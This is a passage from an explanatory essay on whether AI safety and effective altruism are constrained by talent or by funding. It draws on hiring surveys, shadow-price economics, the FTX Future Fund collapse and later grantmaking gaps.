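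The last of the nine corrections was that shortages can change quickly. By late 2018, some posts that had been hard to fill a couple of years earlier were attracting more good applicants than employers could tell apart. Organisations usually describe what they need over the next year or so, but someone who retrains is preparing for the next five to 20 years of a career. A truthful survey answer can therefore be out of date before a reader acts on it.

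### Senior and junior people

In October 2018, one commenter thought that "talent" covered two labour markets, and that "talent-constrained" was accurate for senior people but misleading for junior ones. In this commenter's view, senior people, including established experts, needed little supervision, and many could supervise others. The standard for senior people was high even within an able community, but there was a place for anyone who met it.

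The commenter thought talented junior candidates would always outnumber the places, because even a manager who did nothing but train them could not look after dozens at a time. Applying was still worthwhile, because an excellent junior might be three times as useful as a very good one, but most of the very good ones would not get a job. The commenter admitted that the two groups did not correspond exactly to age or seniority. In the discussion of Behar's essay, another participant distinguished between specialists and generalists instead, saying that the movement could supply plenty of able, motivated generalists but many vacancies required particular expertise.

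Whether an organisation is short of talent depends on who counts as "qualified", as Open Philanthropy's 2018 recruitment of research analysts shows. More than a hundred applicants had very strong CVs and seemed to share its aims, and some people concluded that it no longer lacked talent. Todd disagreed in the podcast *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020). Open Philanthropy had given trials to 12 people and hired only five, though it could have afforded more. Todd inferred that it was still short of people who could "hit the ground running" as researchers.

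But Todd also said he did not know Open Philanthropy's reasons, and that training people takes a lot of resources. If Open Philanthropy had had more managers, it might have hired some of the other seven and taught them the job. How qualified an applicant needs to be depends partly on how much help the organisation can give a new recruit, so a lack of qualified applicants and a lack of capacity to train them are not fully separate problems. In the same conversation, Todd said 80,000 Hours should probably stop talking about talent constraints.

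### What the confusion cost

Nobody has counted the people who changed career because they had heard that talent was scarce, so the evidence of harm comes from individual accounts. Behar quoted a recent graduate of one of the world's leading universities who had been heavily involved in effective altruism as a student. The graduate had applied for more than 20 jobs in seven months without success, and wrote that this had worsened their depression and anxiety. The commenter who separated senior from junior roles worried about a hypothetical 23-year-old management consultant who hears that the movement needs good people, leaves a promising job and keeps applying for roles without getting one. The consultant ends up worse off with less to donate, and no organisation is better staffed.

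In April 2019, 80,000 Hours added a notice to Todd's original essay, saying that the term had caused confusion and that the page might mislead anyone who did not also read the clarifications. In posts from late 2018, it had already advised readers to test their suitability with little effort, for instance by talking to a few people or sending one application, and to keep a backup plan. This advice was sound, but it came almost three years after the essay.

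The same misunderstanding was still common in 2026, in slightly different words. In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, Nick (2026) asked how that message could be true when each new job opening seemed to attract hundreds of applicants, many with elite credentials. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, replied that people with excellent credentials often lacked the skills and background knowledge a role required. Barnes added that needing more people to work on a problem "doesn't necessarily mean that orgs have the management capacity to absorb more people."

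Nick replied that in that case the bottleneck was management, and asked why funders were not paying for more managers and better training. Another participant compared the appeal for people to a restaurant that advertises a dish all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. The advertisement may describe the dish accurately, but most of those who crossed town for it will not come back. A further reply defended the appeal as true for people who suited the available jobs, and doubted that anyone could say so without also putting off the few whom employers needed. That is a real difficulty, but it leaves the burden on applicants. One of them, a parent of small children with a demanding job and little time for applications, wrote that if organisations could fill their posts with recent graduates of elite colleges, "I'd like to know that".

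80,000 Hours has since specified which people it means. According to a 2026 forum post, *Why it's so hard to get experienced senior managers for EA*, it now says that AI safety organisations lack senior managers, strategists and operational leaders rather than funding. This at least makes clear that the vacancies are not for new graduates. But the post raises much the same question as Naik did in 2014, which is why organisations don't just hire experienced people if the work is so important. It suggests that they may often want only senior people who already belong to the movement, in which case their hiring criteria create part of the shortage.

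## How could one tell which input is the bottleneck?

Economists describe how inputs become output with a production function, a rule that gives the most output obtainable from any combination of inputs. For AI safety, the inputs might be junior researchers (J), mentors (M) and compute (K), and the output might be the useful research done in a year (Y):

Y = F(J, M, K)

Nobody knows what this function looks like for AI safety, and people don't agree on how to measure useful research. Writing it down still helps because it replaces "What are we short of?" with the more exact question "How much would Y rise if one input grew slightly and the others stayed the same?" The extra output per unit of added input is that input's shadow price, so the shadow price of mentors is ∂F/∂M.

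The textbook chapter *The Shadow Value* explains the idea with a firm that cannot change its stock of machinery in the short run. The owner can still work out how much one more machine would add to profit. That amount is zero if the firm already has the most profitable number of machines, and negative if it has too many and cannot sell them. A field can also have too much of an input, for instance if extra juniors take up so much of their mentors' attention that everyone's work gets worse.

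Money needs separate treatment because it does no research itself. If a funder spends a fixed budget as well as it can, the shadow price of money is the extra research the funder would get from one more dollar. Mathematicians calculate this with a Lagrange multiplier, which measures how fast the best achievable result improves as a limit loosens. *Optimization with an equality constraint*, a page from a mathematics course for economists, checks this in a simple case, maximizing x² when x must equal c. The best result is c², which grows at the rate 2c as c increases, and the multiplier is also 2c.

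A high shadow price does not by itself make an input the bottleneck, because the input may also be expensive. The bottleneck is the input with the highest

shadow price ÷ full cost of one more unit

The full cost of a mentor includes the salary, the search, any training, and the work colleagues would have done instead of recruiting. If a mentor adds twice as much as a junior but costs three times as much to find and employ, hiring the junior is better value. Each cost should count only once. *The Precise Management Meaning of a Shadow Price* warns that managers can make bad decisions by treating a shadow price as the most they should pay for an input, because the calculation may already have subtracted some of the input's costs.

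### Forty mentors and 400 juniors

Suppose juniors produce useful research only under supervision, each mentor can supervise six of them, and the field has 40 mentors and 400 juniors. The number of supervised juniors is the smaller of J and 6M:

min(400, 6 × 40) = 240

The other 160 juniors have no mentor. Ten more juniors would lengthen the queue without adding any research, while one more mentor would supervise six of those waiting. Mentors are therefore the bottleneck even if each costs 50 times as much as a junior, because juniors have a shadow price of zero, however little they cost to hire.

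Adding mentors would eventually make juniors the bottleneck. The first 26 new mentors would each take six juniors from the queue, the 27th would take the last four, and the 28th would have nobody to supervise.

A better method of supervision also has a shadow price. If each of the 40 mentors learned to supervise seven juniors instead of six, the field would gain places for 40 more juniors, about as many as seven new mentors would add. A field that lacks mentors might therefore do better to relieve its existing mentors of paperwork than to look for new ones.

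In practice, mentors have no exact limit on how many juniors they can take. Most could take one more and give each a little less attention, and some juniors would manage with very little help. The more easily a field can make such adjustments, the less likely it is to have a clear bottleneck.

### When one input can replace another

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. The supervision example has a σ of zero, since no number of juniors can replace a mentor. A common way to model less rigid cases is a production function with the same elasticity at every level of the inputs. For labour (L) and compute (K) with equal weights, it is

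F = (½Lʳ + ½Kʳ)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × K. In every case the shadow price of labour is ½(F/L)^(1/σ) and that of compute is ½(F/K)^(1/σ). Dividing the first by the second gives

shadow price of labour ÷ shadow price of compute = (K/L)^(1/σ)

Now suppose a research group has four units of compute for each unit of labour, so that the ratio is 4^(1/σ).

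| σ | Shadow price of labour ÷ shadow price of compute | Extra output if labour doubles | Extra output if compute doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 67% | 11% |
| 1 | 4 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 2 | 30% | 63% |

A unit of labour adds more output than a unit of compute in every row, because labour is scarcer. If labour also costs four times as much per unit, the better purchase depends on σ. At σ = 0.5, labour still gives four times as much output per dollar as compute, so labour is the bottleneck. At σ = 1, the two give the same output per dollar. At σ = 2, compute gives twice as much per dollar, so the group should buy more compute even though it already has more compute than labour.

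One input is clearly the bottleneck only when the inputs are poor substitutes for each other. At σ = 0.1 the ratio of shadow prices is about a million, which no realistic difference in cost could outweigh, whereas at σ = 10 it is only about 1.15, and the answer depends almost entirely on what the inputs cost. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point about research at AI companies, where whether a shortage of staff, experimental compute or data slows progress depends on how far other inputs can make up for it. Even there, the estimates are inconclusive. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) put σ for compute and labour at 2.58 or at roughly zero, depending on how they set up the model.

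In its 2017 survey, 80,000 Hours compared doubling funding with doubling the pool of applicants. Doubling adds many units of a plentiful input and few of a scarce one, so the answers do not directly compare shadow prices. They identify the bottleneck only if both doublings cost the same, as they do in the table, where the group spends equal amounts on labour and compute.

Bottlenecks should also shrink when funders notice them. In the σ = 0.5 case, a funder that gets four times as much per dollar from labour as from compute should keep buying labour. Doubling the group's labour leaves it with two units of compute per unit of labour, which lowers the ratio of shadow prices from 16 to 4, and labour is then no longer better value than compute. If funders know what they are doing, the last dollar should achieve about the same wherever they spend it. Someone who says that AI safety is badly short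 of one input should therefore be able to explain why funders have not already bought more of it. Funders may have misjudged its value, they may be unable to buy it quickly, or it may cost far more than it seems.

### Is a talent shortage only low pay?

If money can bring in more people, an employer that cannot fill a post should offer higher pay. *Demand and Supply*, a chapter from a National Bureau of Economic Research book, gives the textbook argument that engineers' salaries rise when employers want more engineers than there are. Higher pay attracts more people to the work and leads some employers to manage with fewer, until supply matches demand. On this view, a shortage lasts only if some employers refuse to pay the going rate.

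Low pay could also explain why organisations lack experienced people in particular. In *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market*, Behar argues that low pay deters senior candidates more than junior ones, because senior people can usually earn much more elsewhere and are more likely to have children and mortgages. Behar also thinks younger people care more about the status and sense of belonging that a job in the movement provides. If so, employers that pay everyone modestly should attract plenty of able graduates but few experienced managers, which is roughly what employers reported.

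But a higher offer can cost far more than the new person's salary. In the earlier example from 80,000 Hours, ten equally paid staff all get a 10% rise so that an eleventh will join. The recruit then costs 2.1 old salaries, of which 1.1 is the recruit's pay and 1 is the rises for everyone else. With n existing staff and a rise of r, the cost is 1 + r(n + 1) old salaries, so with 50 staff and the same 10% rise, one recruit would cost 6.1. The rise is better value if it attracts several people or makes existing staff less likely to leave.

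An employer could avoid most of this cost by raising only the newcomer's pay, but many are reluctant. According to Behar, about a third of those who answered a question about pay in the 2017 survey worried that they would have to give existing staff a rise as well. Capital Gains, a finance newsletter, argues for paying the individual more, because finding the right person is extremely expensive and the extra salary needed to hire them is comparatively small. That seems right for a rare senior recruit whose colleagues would accept the difference, but it is less useful when hiring a junior analyst to work alongside four others.

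The gain to employers from raising salaries also depends on how many more people they attract. One leader 80,000 Hours surveyed in 2017 guessed that paying 50% more would bring in about 10% more hires and make existing staff perhaps 5–10% more productive, but raise total costs by about 30%. Another wrote that qualified people "just don't really exist", and a third faced institutional limits on pay. Others would have raised salaries, and one blamed a shortage of trust and training. These quick guesses come only from respondents who had rated the problem highly.

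In a discussion of *Talent gaps from the perspective of a talent limited organization* (2017), a small charity's representative said that it had tried salaries between $10,000 and $50,000 without getting more applicants with the traits it wanted. When questioned, the representative explained that the charity had never advertised a job at $50,000, but had asked candidates in late interviews what they hoped to earn. People put off by the advertised pay never reached those interviews, so the charity had not tested whether a higher salary would attract them.

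A shortage of workers may last for years even when employers are willing to pay more. Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, studied the American market for engineers and scientists, where employers complained of shortages while salaries were rising. If demand keeps growing, the salary needed to fill every post can rise as fast as employers raise their offers. AI safety has grown quickly enough for this to be plausible.

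If one safety nonprofit outbids another for a researcher, the field gains only the difference in the value of the researcher's work between the two jobs. Higher pay adds people to the field only if it attracts them from outside, keeps those who would have left, or encourages others to train.

Funders can also improve a job without raising the salary, for example by offering longer grants. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* argues that experienced people want at least two years of secure funding, while academic and philanthropic funders commonly give one-off or one-year grants. Longer grants are riskier for the funder, which may have to keep paying for a project that no longer looks promising.

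Finding and training people can also be cheaper than a general pay rise. In the ten-person organisation, where the old salary was $100,000, attracting one more person through higher pay costs $110,000 a year more than hiring somebody at the old rate. If a programme could train a suitable person for $200,000 who would accept the old salary, it would pay for itself in under two years. This calculation assumes that the trainee would not have to wait for a mentor. Several leaders in 2017 wanted to spend money on finding and training people, through fellowships, academic posts, or programmes to identify and train newcomers.

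Talent can be scarce at the same organisation even when funders spend sensibly. Suppose it has raised salaries as far as is worthwhile, so that one more recruit would be worth about $210,000 a year, the same as the cost of attracting them by raising everyone's pay again. A suitable person who applies and accepts the present $100,000 salary is then worth more than twice what they cost. The organisation would be very glad to hire them, even though it has no better way to spend its money. Low pay therefore explains only part of the shortage, and probably more of it for senior people than for juniors.

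### Vacancies, salaries and rejected grants

Development economists have a similar problem when they advise poor countries, which may lack roads, credit, electricity and skilled workers all at once. They look for the obstacle whose removal would raise growth most. OPM's *Why do we need diagnostics?* describes the final step as estimating the shadow price of each constraint and comparing them. According to the economist Ricardo Hausmann's page on Harvard's Growth Lab, the binding constraint will usually be in short supply and therefore expensive.

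Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, show why a country cannot assume that it lacks education just because education is useful. Ghana and Thailand both expanded schooling after 1970. By 2005 Thailand had only reached the level of schooling Ghana had in 2000, but Thai incomes had risen enormously while Ghana's had stagnated. This suggests that something other than a lack of schooling was holding Ghana's economy back, though it doesn't prove that schooling was useless there, and much of it may have taught pupils little. Santos and Hani distinguish three possible problems: a country may have too few skills, its skilled people may be in the wrong jobs or unable to reach the firms that need them, or hiring may be too costly or risky. More training directly addresses only the first.

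It is hard to tell these explanations apart by looking at vacancies in AI safety. According to *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, openings for researchers often attract dozens of qualified people, while other roles may attract hundreds of applications, only zero to five of them from people who meet the core requirements. These figures come from experience and anecdotes. The requirements include strong commitment to the mission and a good knowledge of AI safety, so a different employer might count many more applicants as qualified. The contrast between the two kinds of role is still useful, because the same sort of employer reported both.

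Acceptance rates are a worse measure, because a low rate mostly shows that many people applied. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, which might suggest a surplus of talent or very demanding standards. But a forum commenter replying to 80,000 Hours pointed out that Walmart had accepted about 2.6% of applicants in Washington, D.C.

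Vacancies can also be missing where the shortage is worst, because an organisation with nobody to supervise a junior won't advertise for one. In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs a large AI safety fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that a lack of senior supervisors was making organisations extremely selective. An employer short of supervisors would be selective, because it would want people who need very little supervision. The interviews are better evidence than acceptance rates, though MATS has an interest in how others see the market for its graduates.

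Pay should be a better, though imperfect, sign of scarcity, since employers tend to raise it when they struggle to find people. Nonprofits often set salaries by custom, and AI companies pay researchers according to their value to the company, which may have little to do with safety. Behar's proposed salary survey would at least distinguish employers that pay well and still cannot hire from those that have never tried paying well.

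One can estimate the shadow price of money by looking at the best projects that funders turned down. If many were good, another million dollars would have achieved a lot. Open Philanthropy could check this for the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants because it had paid for the projects below the cut-off, but most rejected projects have no record of this kind. A funder may also reject a good proposal because nobody has time to investigate it, in which case the missing input is a grantmaker and a larger budget would change little. People who expect a rejection may never apply, so a short list of good rejected proposals doesn't show that money is plentiful.

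### Asking people what they would trade

Survey questions address shadow prices more directly, but respondents have to estimate them in their heads. In the 2017 comparison, the median estimates were that doubling funding would do 28% more good and doubling applicants would do 40% more. The middle 80% of answers ranged from 4% to 71% for funding and from 22% to 86% for applicants. With only 18 respondents and so much overlap, the difference is suggestive at best.

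80,000 Hours also asked 20 people at the same event how much good a well-informed donor would do by winning and giving away $1 billion, compared with $100 million. Their median guess was 4.5 times as much. Each dollar of the larger sum would then do a bit less than half as much good on average, so respondents expected diminishing returns but did not think extra money would soon become useless.

The fullest recent attempt is the survey that Moss and Sleegers ran for Rethink Priorities with the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours. Its 25 respondents attended the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of leaders of organisations that build and support the effective altruism movement. The organisers had invited them largely for their views on branding and funding. The survey therefore provides little direct evidence about AI safety laboratories, but its questions about hiring were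 much better than those in earlier surveys.

Respondents imagined a typical hiring round and gave the sum that would make them indifferent between their first and second choices. They also gave the sum that would make them indifferent to leaving the post empty, and the sum that would be worth as much to the whole movement as gaining a person with the same lifetime potential as a typical hire.

| Average value of… | Junior | Senior |
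|---|---|---|
| the first choice over the second | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| the second choice over an empty post | $189,667 | $994,722 |
| filling the post over leaving it empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| a similar person joining the movement | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

The first row is the most useful for an applicant, because an organisation that lost its first choice would usually hire its second. In both columns, the figure in that row is about a third of the value of filling the post, so an applicant who judged their contribution by the third row would overestimate it about threefold, unless the runner-up found equally useful work elsewhere.

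These figures are far below the averages from earlier surveys, which exceeded $1 million for a junior and $7 million for a senior. Much of the drop probably comes from the wording, since the earlier questions asked about losing an existing employee and did not allow for a replacement. The drop is therefore not evidence that talent had become less scarce.

It is unclear whether respondents subtracted salaries from their answers. The median respondent valued a second-choice junior hire at $95,000 more than an empty post. Moss and Sleegers note that this is close to the cost of employing someone, and suggest that the second choice may often not be worth hiring. But an organisation that leaves a post empty keeps the salary, so a careful respondent would have subtracted it before naming a sum. In that case, the second choice would be worth $95,000 more than they cost. The two readings lead to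 opposite hiring decisions, and the question did not include instructions on whether to subtract salary.

The lifetime values are harder to believe. One commenter calculated that the figure for a senior person equals the advantage of getting the first choice in about 16 separate hires, which would take 161 years at ten years per job. Moss replied that the value of a filled post was a better comparison, and that respondents typically put the lifetime value at about five times that. A career could include five worthwhile jobs, and people may also become more useful with experience or contribute outside their jobs.

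Respondents could also use more money. They estimated how large a one-year grant their organisation could take before an extra dollar became less than half as cost-effective as at present. Excluding one respondent who would have passed the money on to others, the median was $5 million, the mean about $7.8 million and the total $86.25 million. Five smaller organisations outside the meeting gave a median of $1 million. These answers make it less likely that organisations valued hires highly only because they had no use for donations. They also suggest that many of these organisations wanted both people and money.

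When respondents rated the skills most worth recruiting for over the next five years, leadership and strategy averaged 6.8 out of 7, and management, government expertise and media experience also scored well. Technical skills generally scored lower, and philosophical training averaged 3.0. Respondents thought 26.8% of the movement's resources should go to AI, more than to any other single cause, and strongly agreed that AI safety needed many more people from outside effective altruism. Yet they rated outreach to very rich people as 7.5 times as valuable as outreach to students at leading universities. This is surprising for a movement that supposedly has money and lacks talent, though some respondents were included because they worked as fundraisers.

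The dollar figures are all rough estimates. Respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and two later wrote that they had felt rushed. Answers to each hiring question typically varied by a factor of 100 to 1,000, so a few very high answers could pull up the averages. Some respondents also found the questions hard to understand.

The ratio between the values given for senior and junior staff is probably more reliable than either value, because a respondent who exaggerates one is likely to exaggerate the other. On every question, the median respondent valued senior people at four to five times as much as juniors. Moss and Sleegers think many organisations pay seniors less than four to five times what they pay juniors. If a senior person costs twice as much as a junior, the organisation gets at least twice as much value per dollar from the senior. That advantage would disappear if finding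 the senior person took enough of everyone else's time, which the survey did not ask about.

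## What happened to AI safety funding when FTX collapsed?

In July 2021, Todd estimated in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism's causes, which included malaria nets and animal welfare as well as AI. That was more than four times as much as in 2015, and two fortunes made up 85% of the money.

| Donors | Committed ($ billion) | How Todd reached the figure |
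|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | 22.5 | 90% of Moskovitz's estimated wealth |
| Founders of FTX | 16.5 | mainly the value of their shares in a July 2021 funding round |
| GiveWell's other donors | 3.3 | $100 million a year, treated as a permanent income |
| Other cryptocurrency donors | 2.0 | a rough guess |
| Members of two pledge schemes | 1.3 | pledges, reduced for people who would not keep them |
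| Others | 0.5 | a guess |

Todd warned that most of these numbers were off the top of his head and that the total could easily be wrong by $10 billion. The FTX figure was the most fragile, because FTX was a private cryptocurrency exchange and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, could not have sold much of his stake without bringing down the price. Todd wrote that a market crash or a competitor could easily wipe out 80% of FTX's value.

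He then compared the money with the people it could employ. In a deliberately rough illustration for 2021, he assumed $50 billion of capital and 7,500 people, of whom 30% would work for the movement's donors at $100,000 each:

salaries: 7,500 × 30% × $100,000 = $225 million a year

income from capital: 2% × $50 billion = $1 billion a year

Todd called the difference of $775 million a year a funding overhang, meaning money that is committed to a cause but cannot yet be spent well. The same calculation for 2015 gave $125 million. He expected the overhang to last at least five more years, and encouraged people early in their careers to look seriously at other options before choosing to earn to give.

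By October Todd regretted the phrase "funding overhang". In a talk that 80,000 Hours published as *The growth of effective altruism*, he said it had misled people into thinking grants were easy to get, much as "talent-constrained" had made them think jobs were. Funders were holding money back for projects they thought far better than the good ones already available. In global health, for instance, a new charity had to compete with malaria nets, which GiveWell rated 15 times as cost-effective as giving poor people cash.

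The funding overhang lasted about a year. Four months before FTX failed, Todd (2022) wrote in *Let's stop saying funding overhang* that it seemed to have gone away because technology shares and cryptocurrencies had fallen. He preferred to talk about a bar, the level of cost-effectiveness a project must reach to be worth funding. For longtermist work, which aims to protect humanity's long-run future and includes much of AI safety, he guessed that the bar had dropped from 10 units in 2015 to 2 at the height of the boom and since risen to 3.

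### The Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund, through which Bankman-Fried funded longtermist causes, opened in February 2022 and aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023). By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million. Of these, 76 were for AI, worth about $20 million, and the AI total had probably reached $32 million by August. The fund was already a large funder compared with Open Philanthropy, which gave AI safety roughly $73 million in all of 2022.

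The FTX Future Fund also made grants unusually quickly. *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) explained that the fund would give part-time grantmakers, called regrantors, their own budgets because large funders don't always know about the best opportunities. The first 21 had between $250,000 and a few million dollars each, and by April there were more than 100. When a regrantor proposed a grant, the fund's staff checked it for conflicts of interest and possible harm, usually within 72 hours. Regrantors found 60 of the 76 AI projects, though these accounted for only about $11 million of the $20 million. Funding was much harder to win through an open competition, which drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks, of which the fund supported 69.

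The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned as FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. In an open letter quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), they warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor." Nonlinear, a small nonprofit, offered emergency grants of under $10,000 to people who had been counting on the money. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, Open Philanthropy invited requests from grantees who had never received their money and from those who had but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. It also paused most of its own new longtermist commitments, for what it hoped would be about a month, while it decided how far to raise its bar for funding.

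Grantees who had already been paid could not be sure of keeping the money. American bankruptcy law lets the people winding up a failed company reclaim some of its past payments (a clawback). Payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy, from about 11 August 2022, were most at risk, but claims alleging fraud could go back two years.

The larger recipients were most at risk of having to return money. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to pay $26.8 million, as Robinson announced in *EV updates*. BERI, a Berkeley nonprofit that supports university research on existential risks, returned all its FTX money. In October 2023 the bankrupt company's lawyers asked a court to let them demand records from the Center for AI Safety, which had received $6.5 million between May and September 2022, according to crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments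 to Center for AI Safety*. They also filed a complaint against Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong. Lightcone says it had received about $4 million and spent nearly all of it before FTX failed.

Most small grantees had less to worry about. A commenter on *Habryka's quick takes* pointed to court papers in which FTX's lawyers accepted that suing many small recipients would cost more than it was worth. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that the deadline for new claims passed in November 2024, though this did not protect anyone whom FTX had already sued or who had agreed to extend the deadline. One grantee, who was probably safe by then, replied that they had donated their entire grant to charities for the world's poor.

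### The squeeze of 2023

Open Philanthropy could not simply replace the lost money. Its assets had also fallen by half, though they later recovered, according to a summary of its *Our Progress in 2023*, and it expected more applicants because FTX's grantees needed another funder. It therefore planned to fund a smaller share of longtermist proposals and, in some cases, to make smaller grants.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly makes small grants to individuals and new projects, published the most detailed figures on the funding squeeze. Applications had risen from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023, and the amount granted had risen from $1.3 million to $9.1 million, its outgoing chair wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*.

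In an appeal that summer, Linch (2023), one of the fund's managers, calculated that it could usefully spend $1 million a month, even after raising its bar for grants in response to the FTX collapse. With running costs, it needed $6.2 million for six months and expected only about $700,000 in donations. Open Philanthropy had supplied 40% of its money in 2022 but was replacing its fixed grant with a temporary offer to add $2 to every $1 that others gave, up to $3.5 million. That would turn $700,000 into $2.1 million and leave a gap of $4.1 million. In *EA Funds organisational update*, calebp, the head of the fund's parent organisation, similarly expected to turn away about $640,000 of worthwhile projects every month.

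Part of this gap came from a reform rather than the crash. In the same update, Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy explained that the matching offer was meant to make the fund less dependent on Open Philanthropy's opinion of it. Both organisations also hoped grantees would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy if they had somewhere else to apply. A fixed grant would have closed more of the gap but left the fund less independent.

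The fund's managers thought they were turning down good work. Lawrence Chan wanted to fund between a third and a half of a batch of AI safety applications he had assessed, a much higher proportion than the fund could afford. Oliver Habryka thought the next $1.3 million would pay for some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker, partly because many graduates of the MATS fellowship were asking for money to continue their research. Both were helping to raise money for the fund, although Habryka also volunteered doubts about the fund and wasn't sure it could spend more than about $2 million well.

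Donors could judge for themselves from disguised examples published by the Long-Term Future Fund. Few funders publish anything like this. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* described invented but representative projects that the fund would support at different levels of fundraising. A follow-up later in 2023 described the most promising applications it had rejected for lack of money, with each example based on one to three real applications. A third post, *The Grant Decision Boundary*, covered projects it had narrowly accepted or rejected. One was a six-month stipend for someone to continue independent AI safety research, including work on detecting deception. Another such stipend would have paid for half a year of one person's time, which is useful only if the person can work well with little supervision.

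The worst of the shortage passed quickly. By 13 September 2023 the fund had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the matching offer. Linch no longer considered the fund "very funding constrained" for the next six months, though it could still make good grants with more money. Donors had used up the matching offer by 21 December.

### What the largest funder would not support

The next shortage had little to do with FTX. In June 2024, *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 2024) reported that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation was withdrawing from several areas. A year earlier, Lightcone had already received an "exit grant" of $370,000 for part of its work, included in $2.96 million of support over two years (Open Philanthropy, *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support*, 2023). In late 2024, it appealed to the public for about $3 million in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its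 people*, citing "a shifting funding landscape".

Todd (2025), who had just helped recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that good applicants were short of money for reasons unrelated to their quality. Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety but had stopped supporting many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on whether AI systems might be sentient, and the community around LessWrong. Other groups could not take its money even if it approved of them. Some think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear to be under American influence, and a foundation cannot legally give to political campaigns.

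Todd guessed that organisations in these categories could apply for only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He estimated that, in the funding round he had worked on, they faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as other applicants did. If he was right, a donor could achieve considerably more by supporting the best of them than by adding to what Good Ventures already funded. Spreading the risk also had some advantage, because even the organisations Good Ventures supported often relied on it for 80% of their income.

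These gaps existed while the largest funder was approaching its planned rate of spending. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* explains that Good Ventures was nearing the level that would let its founders give away their fortune in their lifetimes, and that Open Philanthropy was also trying to advise other donors. Todd expected new donors to fill the most pressing gaps within a couple of years, and he thought this was a reason to give immediately.

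### Had money been the constraint all along?

Money could have been plentiful before FTX collapsed and scarce afterwards, so the shortage in 2023 doesn't show that earlier talk of missing talent was mistaken. Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *What I mean by "funding overhang"*, describes a flow of people with projects and a flow of money to pay for them. If there is more money than good projects, most extra money goes into savings, whereas if there is too little money for the good projects, most extra people replace somebody else. Cotton-Barratt thought longtermist work had more money than good projects in July 2022, but that this had not been true ten years earlier and probably would not be true forever.

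Suppose a field has 300 good projects a year, each costing $50,000, and funders have $20 million to spend. All 300 go ahead for $15 million, and another million would add nothing. If the funders then lose $10 million, they can pay for only 200 projects, and each extra $50,000 would fund one more. The damage shows how much the field needed the money it lost, but not whether it could have used more before the loss.

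An archive page, *Long-Term Future Fund*, preserves an earlier statement by the fund's managers that a lack of good applications probably limited EA Funds more than a lack of money or staff time did. By 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund was rejecting applications it considered good because it didn't have enough money to fund them. Far more people were also applying, so it would probably have needed more money even if FTX had survived.

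But the idea of a single large overhang was misleading even in 2021. Without the FTX money and with only half of Moskovitz and Tuna's, Todd's $46 billion falls to about $18 billion. Spending 2% of that a year would still provide about $370 million, well above the $225 million needed for salaries in his illustration. By this calculation, the movement should have had money to spare in 2023, and it probably did, in the sense that Open Philanthropy still expected to spend billions of dollars over the coming decades. But Open Philanthropy was deliberately saving much of that money for later, and applicants to other funds could not draw on it.

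The Long-Term Future Fund was short $640,000 a month, or $7.7 million a year, roughly a tenth of what Open Philanthropy gave AI safety in 2022. The shortage was therefore small compared with the field's total budget, but it was severe for people who depended on small grants. Open Philanthropy's typical AI safety grant was about $265,000, compared with $23,000 at the Long-Term Future Fund. In mid-2023, Open Philanthropy also had no open application process for technical safety research, so an independent researcher who needed six months' salary had few other places to apply. Giving Open Philanthropy more money would not necessarily have helped these researchers, because it was also short of staff to assess proposals.

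Established organisations were in a better position. Open Philanthropy promised to honour its existing commitments and to prevent damaging disruption to its main grantees. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave AI safety about $13 million in its first round of 2023, compared with $7 million in all of 2022. Redwood Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI were among the recipients. For organisations like these, the collapse is weak evidence against the leaders' earlier claim that good staff were harder to find than money. The organisations that Good Ventures had decided not to fund were short of money whatever their size, and a rise in Facebook's share price would not have helped them.

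## Will wealth from AI company shares end the shortage of money?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its founders, about half its staff and the company itself have promised to give away shares worth roughly $250 billion at the listing price. The OpenAI Foundation has another $167 billion. Philanthropists expect to give AI safety a little over $1.5 billion in 2026, so an extra 1% of this money each year would almost quadruple the field's income. But hardly any of it has reached a charity so far, and most of it may go to other causes.

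### Who has promised what

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. They have not announced who will receive the money. They could use existing charities, their own foundations or donor-advised funds (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor hands over cash or shares, gets the tax deduction immediately, and recommends grants from the account later, with no deadline.

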